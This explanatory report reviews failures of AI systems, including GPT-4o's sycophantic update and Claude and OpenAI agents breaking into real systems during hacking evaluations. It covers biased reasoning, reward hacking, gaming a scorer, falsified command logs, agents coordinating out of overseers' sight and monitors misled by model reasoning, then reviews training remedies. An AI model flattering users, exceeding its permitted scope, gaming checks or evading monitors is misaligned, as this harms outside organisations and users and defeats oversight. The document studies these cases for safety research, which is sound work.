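California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise first met with regulators. Cruise staff had planned to let a video show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead.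 Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

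OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

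A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can lead training to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, even though neither signal has changed and each may still be useful.

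Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A trial that relies on users' approval is a poor check on a model trained to win that approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human judges similarly approved more of a model's answers after training, although hardly any more of them were correct.

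OpenAI's expert testers came closest to noticing the fault. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The cause was goal misspecification, because the mixture of rewards reinforced behaviour OpenAI did not want. OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each reward or any measurements like the over-optimisation curves for reward models, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed or whether less training would have avoided the problem.

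A shift in how people used ChatGPT made the fault more serious. OpenAI acknowledged that users relied on the model for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Agreeing with someone who is angry or about to make a rash decision can do much more damage than flattering them about a holiday plan. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI did not report how many people the update harmed.

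After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good
- invite some users to test new models before release
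- give more weight to long-term user satisfaction in training.

Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, since a person may enjoy flattery for months. The power to block a release may be more useful because it lets OpenAI act on evidence other than users' approval.

### Zillow's home purchases

The US property website Zillow ran a programme called Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. To make a profit, Zillow had to predict at the time of purchase what each home would later sell for. The programme's revenue rose from $186 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $1.17 billion in the same quarter of 2021.

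House prices were also rising at a record rate. Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*, cites a national index that rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021. Rising prices can hide overpayment. If a company pays 5% too much for a home and sells it four months later, in a market rising by 20% a year, the home gains about 6% and the company still makes a small profit before its other costs. If prices are flat, the company loses nearly 5%.

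On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme, and about 2,000 people lost their jobs. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but later reported that its losses on homes that quarter were lower. In *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022), The Real Deal put the programme's loss for 2021 at more than $880 million.

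The cause is disputed. In the November announcement, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said was far greater than the company had anticipated. If he is right, the model had the right target but predicted it badly, which would be a capability failure.

Zillow had given a different explanation in October, when it stopped signing new contracts and cited a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In its results, Zillow also attributed low third-quarter revenue to limits on renovation and resale. Delays would have made forecasting harder by lengthening the time between purchase and sale. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) concluded that Zillow had misread the market and overpaid, although the company blamed a labour shortage.

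Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers instead. According to their complaint, published by the law firm KTMC (2026), managers decided that the pricing model was undervaluing homes and causing the company to miss its purchase targets. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a federal court order from the Western District of Washington, summarises the allegations. The investors allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors, so it began Project Ketchup, a programme in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Zillow put about 7,000 homes up for sale for roughly $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. A 7% increase on that price would be $28,000.

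If the investors are right, the managers may have thought the algorithm too cautious when it was more accurate than they were. The harm would then have come from people over-optimising a proxy, the number of homes bought. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. It ruled in August 2024 that the investors could sue as a group, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2025, as Perera (2025) reported in *Zillow Loses 9th Circ. Bid To Undo Investor Class Cert*. In an August 2026 brief, Zillow (2026) urged the US Supreme Court to take up the case.

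Owners' choices may also have turned ordinary errors into losses. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 7.26% for the Zestimate, its public estimate of a home's value, when a home is not on the market. If a company's offers were 7% too high half the time and 7% too low the other half, and owners accepted only the high ones, the company would overpay on every purchase even though its offers were right on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours errors. Zillow's records of rejected offers could help show whether this happened.

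### When each failure could have been noticed

OpenAI had the best chance of preventing harm because it could have tested for sycophancy before the release. It was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. Users' reactions and OpenAI's monitoring still made the fault clear within two days, and OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone at once.

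Cruise was unlikely to discover the fault by driving more. It estimated that such a collision would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so five million miles of driving would produce 0.05 to 0.5 collisions on average. Simulations of a person lying close to the car might have exposed the fault, but somebody would have had to think of testing that situation. Remote supervision was too slow to help, because the car had already started to drag the pedestrian by the time staff connected.

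How early Zillow could have noticed the problem depends on which explanation is correct. If the forecasts were wrong, the company might not have known until it tried to resell the homes, and rising prices could have hidden the errors for longer. If managers were raising the offers, Zillow could have compared each offer with the algorithm's price on the day the offer was made.

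## Investigations of AI agents that harmed real systems

An AI agent is a system that works through long tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. Investigators of an agent have a transcript of its actions and of the reasoning it wrote along the way, and they can restart the model partway through with one detail changed. Exponent could reconstruct the Cruise accident second by second, but it could not rerun the accident with the car given a clearer view of the pedestrian. Anthropic used restarts of this kind after several of its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

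### Four exercises with a way out

Anthropic described four incidents in an assessment it published in September 2026. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet accessible. No prompt specified which systems the model could attack.

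| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | It downloaded users' data and deleted records | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It expected the fictional company to install a certain software package, so it published a malicious one under that name | Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
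| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | It broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It entered an outside organisation's system, changed settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |

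The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs against the same company. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after it broke the target, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. These four incidents do not include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

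### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). It said the prompt had given the models a false picture of their surroundings, and they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also found it hopeful that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising that its target was real, whereas the oldest had carried on.

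The July account already gave one reason to doubt that Mythos 5 had made an innocent mistake. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

The September assessment identified two faults in the models themselves: *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they are doing, and *recklessness*, or persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

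### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each output from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, treated it as simulated in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

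This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, so they had less reason to suspect a simulation. Re-running the model from the middle of the transcript avoids this problem because the transcript still includes the prompt.

Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, after altering the preceding output to make the internet look more genuine. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

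Telling the model bluntly that it had reached a live computer on the public internet did change its behavior. In those re-runs it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about which systems were in bounds also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning.

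Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, the rate had fallen to around 15%. When researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

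Weaker evidence came from a tool Anthropic used to translate the model's internal activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as only a hint that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

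The other two models behaved differently under the same kind of test. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. What mattered was permission:

| Addition to the transcript | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
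| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

The internal research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. When researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed down within 10 actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. That figure isn't enough to tell how long an attack would have lasted. If each stretch of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions, but if its decisions were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. However, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target when it had a way to end the task without penalty.

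Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a monitor, a separate model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and other models graded many of the results. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR staff, is a more limited review based only on Anthropic's August risk report.

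### Repeating the exercise with newer models

A few transcripts can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Some other models had even lower rates, including Opus 4.6 (21%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (12%), so the rate has not fallen steadily from one model to the next.

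Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. But the original incidents show that models can't be relied on to tell fake systems from real ones, so a model that attacks only systems it believes are fake could still harm real ones.

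A second set of simulations used ordinary software and data work instead of hacking. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attempts to cross boundaries are therefore not limited to Mythos 5 or to hacking exercises.

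### What training may have taught

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In about 2% to 4% of reinforcement learning episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training, a model recognised a rule and then argued for not following it. The most common argument was that the tests would not check for compliance. These rates did not rise during training, which suggests the habit was not being directly rewarded.

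A rarer pattern resembles the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks operating mock websites, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying, correctly, that the site was simulated. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic suggests that models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

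An experiment gives firmer evidence about one part of training. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. Later it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a larger set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

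### Missing limits, a false picture or a learned habit

The exercises did not fully specify what Anthropic wanted. The instruction "find the flag" left out "without touching anyone else's computers", which made no difference while the network was sealed. Once the connection was open, finding the flag and staying within the exercise required different behaviour.

This omission explains most of the harm Opus 4.7 caused. The model was mostly right about the facts, and it stopped when the instructions prohibited access. But a person hired to test a company's security would have asked for permission without a reminder, so the model's failure to check is also a fault.

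A false belief about its situation better explains the internal research model's behavior. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and attacked on that basis. But the mistake was not wholly innocent, because fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, while the model itself had labelled only 31% as real. The early Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, but the broken exit command matters as much in its case, since the model had repeatedly tried to do what its developers would have wanted.

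Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a habit learned in training, because evidence about the real world changed its writing far more than its actions. Whether the training rewards were wrong is less clear. If training rewarded cheating on faulty tasks, the cause was goal misspecification. If training correctly rewarded persistence on solvable, simulated tasks, and the model then persisted on a real task that could not be solved, the cause was goal misgeneralisation. Anthropic found signs of both conditions and could not determine how much each contributed.

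### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic began its search after a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained login details and limited private data there. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release.

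OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

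Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but they had read the test's published paper and expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

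A lack of limits explains little here. The instructions told the agents to use one specific weakness in their assigned target, and the agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. They also did not think that Hugging Face was simulated. They were mistaken about the scorer, and this mistake could have led to an attack only if they cared about satisfying the scorer. Højmark and colleagues measured this kind of aim in versions of OpenAI's o3.

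OpenAI's own analysis supports the idea that the behaviour originated in training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this. A reward that reinforces such cheating is misspecified. Anthropic found further support in a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit faulty rewards did so in 38% of runs.

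Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which the desire for a high score does not explain. The agents also adopted one another's goals. OpenAI thinks that their unauthorised communication began as behaviour carried over from training in which agents work together, but it does not attribute the risk-taking to that training. One agent paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

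Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. This weakens their account of the agents' motives, because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not test OpenAI's explanation, because they could not run the main model themselves and its training was outside the scope of their inquiry.

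The incident is also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT would do such things. In a later test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden use of the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of this activity. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

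### The Medicare portal and other websites

Another OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). In September, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach.

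Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes the agent's assignment as health research. If so, the case is important despite the limited detail, because Anthropic considers its own models' behaviour unlikely to arise when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Without the agent's instructions and transcript, outsiders can't tell whether it misunderstood its limits, ignored them or was never given any.

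OpenAI was also slow to disclose other cases. Nolan (2026) reported that a group of its agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki case similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Until one exists, the number of known incidents depends heavily on what companies choose to publish.

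### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR began the list for a risk report covering February and March 2026, and it contains 44 incidents from three sources:

- METR selected 18 from its own tests of models' abilities. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting in a quick review.
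- Another 24 came from public documents, which an AI agent searched. METR included every case described in enough detail, and believes that most happened during real use.
- Companies taking part in the risk assessment shared the other two anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and graded each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

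The list shows that such behaviour occurs across many tasks, but it can't be used to compare companies or calculate a rate. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, a split that may reflect how much each company discloses. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents.

No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its records. This reassuring finding already needs qualifying, because Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. The falsifications they detected were small tests, and they saw no agent succeed in altering its record after the fact.

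METR wants companies to track such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models and examine their training data. With that access, they could check whether training had rewarded cheating, which can't be determined from transcripts of an incident alone.

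### An old fault with new reach

OpenAI presents the cheating behind the Hugging Face attack as a long-standing problem in machine learning. As an earlier example, it cites a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Anthropic similarly regards its incidents as more severe forms of faults it had already reported, not as a new kind of misalignment.

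Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

These views are compatible. The boat-racing agent and the ExploitGym agents both pursued a score at the expense of the task, but the boat-racing agent could not act outside its game, so the worst result was a lost race. The boat-racing example fits the message board less well, because correcting the reward would have fixed that agent, whereas an agent with a well-specified task can still do harm if it accepts a bad goal from another agent.

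## Trials of remedies

Developers can correct a reward only if they know what is wrong with it, and they have reason to move the coin in CoinRun only if they suspect that its position matters. Researchers have also tested remedies that need less foresight, by comparing similar systems with and without them.

### Letting regret choose the training levels

In theory, a policy that minimises its worst-case regret cannot sacrifice much of the intended goal to pursue a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also tested training methods that approximate this ideal. The agent was a mouse on a 15-by-15 grid, and it had one of three tasks. In the first two, it earned a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one task and on a dish in the other, so "go to the corner" and "go to the dish" were possible proxies. The third task was a version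 of Keys and Chests, usually with 3 keys and 10 chests.

In a small share of training levels, the proxy and the intended goal required different behaviour. In these levels, the cheese was away from the corner or the dish, or the maze held 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of these levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%. They then tested the agents on levels of the same kind.

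Standard training, called domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two methods that favour levels with high regret. *Prioritised level replay* samples levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. If 10 of 1,000 sampled levels have the cheese in an unusual place and the mouse ignores it, those 10 stay in the store while levels the mouse has mastered drop out. *ACCEL* does the same but also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

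With standard training, the agents pursued the corner or the keys until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough, close to the 2% that had greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Both regret-based methods worked with fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In the corner task, all versions of these methods learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some learned with even fewer.

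How well the regret-based training methods did depended on how they estimated regret. Training software usually doesn't know the best possible score on a level, so the practical estimate uses the best score the agent has ever achieved there. The researchers also tried an exact version, in which a separate algorithm solved each maze. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

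With the practical estimate of regret, however, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Suppose each chest is worth a point and a level has three chests and ten keys. An agent that wastes its time on keys may never have opened more than one chest there. Its usual score and its best score are then both 1, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is 2. The method therefore discards a level that would have corrected the agent.

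The theorem's guarantee holds however rare the exceptions are, but the practical methods could repeat an exception only after finding one. When training contained no exceptions, ACCEL succeeded only in a variant whose edits could create them. The researchers could solve their mazes exactly, but developers of a language model can't compute the best possible answer to every request. The results with exact regret therefore show what better estimates might achieve, not what developers can do now. The reward was also correct in every level, so these experiments did not test a misspecified reward.

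### Asking an expert

If no simulator contains the situation that matters, a system might instead recognise that its situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tested this with a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. They let it request moves from an expert, another agent trained with the coin in random places. Because the cost of an expert's time varies, they compared methods by how often the agent reached the coin for a given share of steps spent asking. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

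Five of the methods made the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next move, for example when even its most likely move had a low probability. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

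An agent with the wrong goal can still be confident about its next action. The CoinRun agent had run to the wall in every training level, so it became uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level did not end.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It barely improved on the earlier methods when it examined the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. It did better when it examined the agent's internal activity, but no better than asking at random moments, which clearly beat all five methods based on uncertainty.

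Asking for advice at random probably helped because the requests came throughout the level. An agent that asks on 10% of steps and spends 20 steps near the coin has an 88% chance of getting advice there at least once, while an agent that asks only when unsure may get none.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a real developer could not do. Each controller chose at every step whether the agent or the expert would move, and both outperformed every other method. The one that received the screen image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received the agent's internal activity called the expert less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps, against 13.4%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many coins were. This is the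 main evidence that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin, in which case no rule that relies on that activity could respond to the coin.

Language-model agents can represent far more of their surroundings, and their difficulty may lie in acting on that information. In Anthropic's re-runs, for example, Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real and attacked anyway.

### Giving permission for the shortcut

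Developers use inoculation prompting when they expect a model to learn some bad behaviour in training and want to stop it from spreading. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the behaviour, then remove the instruction when the model goes into use. Two papers introduced the technique in October 2025. A month later, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced the broad misalignment they had seen after reward hacking. When the training prompts described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour.

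The usual explanation is that training has less to change when the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 1% of its answers to ordinary requests, and training raises this to 99%. That is an increase of 9.2 in log-odds, and one way for the model to achieve it is to become harmful to its users in general. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the model might already comply 90% of the time. Reaching 99% is then an increase of only 2.4, and ordinary obedience accounts for most of the behaviour. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to change in ways that would affect other requests.

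Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that training favours whichever motivations earn the most reward. If hacks earn more reward, training will favour a model that exploits the grader over one that tries to do what its developers want. Once the developers have permitted the hack, the model that tries to do what they want can use it too and earn nearly as much.

Critics have good grounds for doubting that inoculation removes the bad behaviour. It teaches the model to behave badly when given a certain instruction, then relies on a context shift, the removal of that instruction, to keep the behaviour out of the product. We would therefore expect the behaviour to return when a prompt resembles the original training, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it can. The technique also leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model may keep hacking the tasks on which it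 learned to hack.

### Catching hacks during training

A more direct approach is to have a monitor read the model's work during training and take away reward whenever it finds a hack. But this makes the monitor part of the specified goal. Suppose a hack earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 1 if the monitor catches it. A crude hack that the monitor catches 80% of the time earns −0.6 points on average, while a subtle one that it never catches earns 1. Training therefore removes the crude hack and reinforces the subtle one. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, which can be mistaken for a drop in hacking.

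Hu, Ward and colleagues tested an alternative called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). When the monitor detects a hack, the model still learns from it, but the training software confines the change to a designated set of parameters. The developers delete those parameters after training. In the experiments, this could prevent hacks while still letting the model learn the intended task.

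The remedy could even prevent hacks that the monitor had missed, possibly because detected and undetected hacks come from the same habits. A monitor that recognises only some hacks would then be enough. Hu and colleagues used small models and simple monitors, so it is uncertain whether the habits of a much larger model would separate as cleanly.

### Limiting how far training moves a model

Developers can also limit optimisation without detecting any particular hack. The simplest ways are to stop training early or to add a KL penalty, which had the same effect as stopping early in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Both methods limit how much the model changes, whether the changes are good or bad, so they hold back useful learning along with the hacks.

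In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to restrict the direction instead. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward on versions without the loophole.

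The researchers first compared the main direction in which training had changed the network's weights by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction did not change. In a run without hacking, the average similarity was around 0.8. The direction changed more in a run with hacking, where the average was roughly 0.2 lower and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

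Their remedy starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. The K directions in which this changes each layer most become the trusted ones. During reinforcement learning, each proposed change G to a layer's weights is replaced by

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that mattered more in the clean training. With a single trusted direction, the formula keeps only the part of the change that lies along it. For example, a proposed change of 3 units along that direction and 4 units at right angles to it becomes a change of 3 units along it.

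The comparison included ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that make training smoother. Gradient regularisation penalises large or unstable changes, and sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights that can change slightly with little effect. The table gives the average true reward at its peak and after one and two passes through the training problems.

| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
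|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run, including the ordinary one, had a small KL penalty, so a weak penalty did not prevent the collapse. The runs differ much less in peak true reward than in final true reward, and most of the benefit of trusted directions in this experiment is that nobody has to find the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have kept a true reward of 0.505, close to the best final figure of 0.529. But the proxy reward could not be used to decide when to stop, because it climbed to about 0.9 within 50 steps and stayed high while the true reward collapsed.

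The method delays hacking and may not prevent it. With 5 or 10 trusted directions, the model avoided the loophole until about step 200. Judging by the batch sizes Deng and colleagues give, two passes took roughly 190 steps, so the table seems to end just before those versions began to hack. With one direction, the model had not begun to hack by step 400, but this setting also restricted its learning the most. The study is preliminary and covers one small model with one loophole. The method also needs clean examples of the task, which developers may lack when they can't write a good reward.

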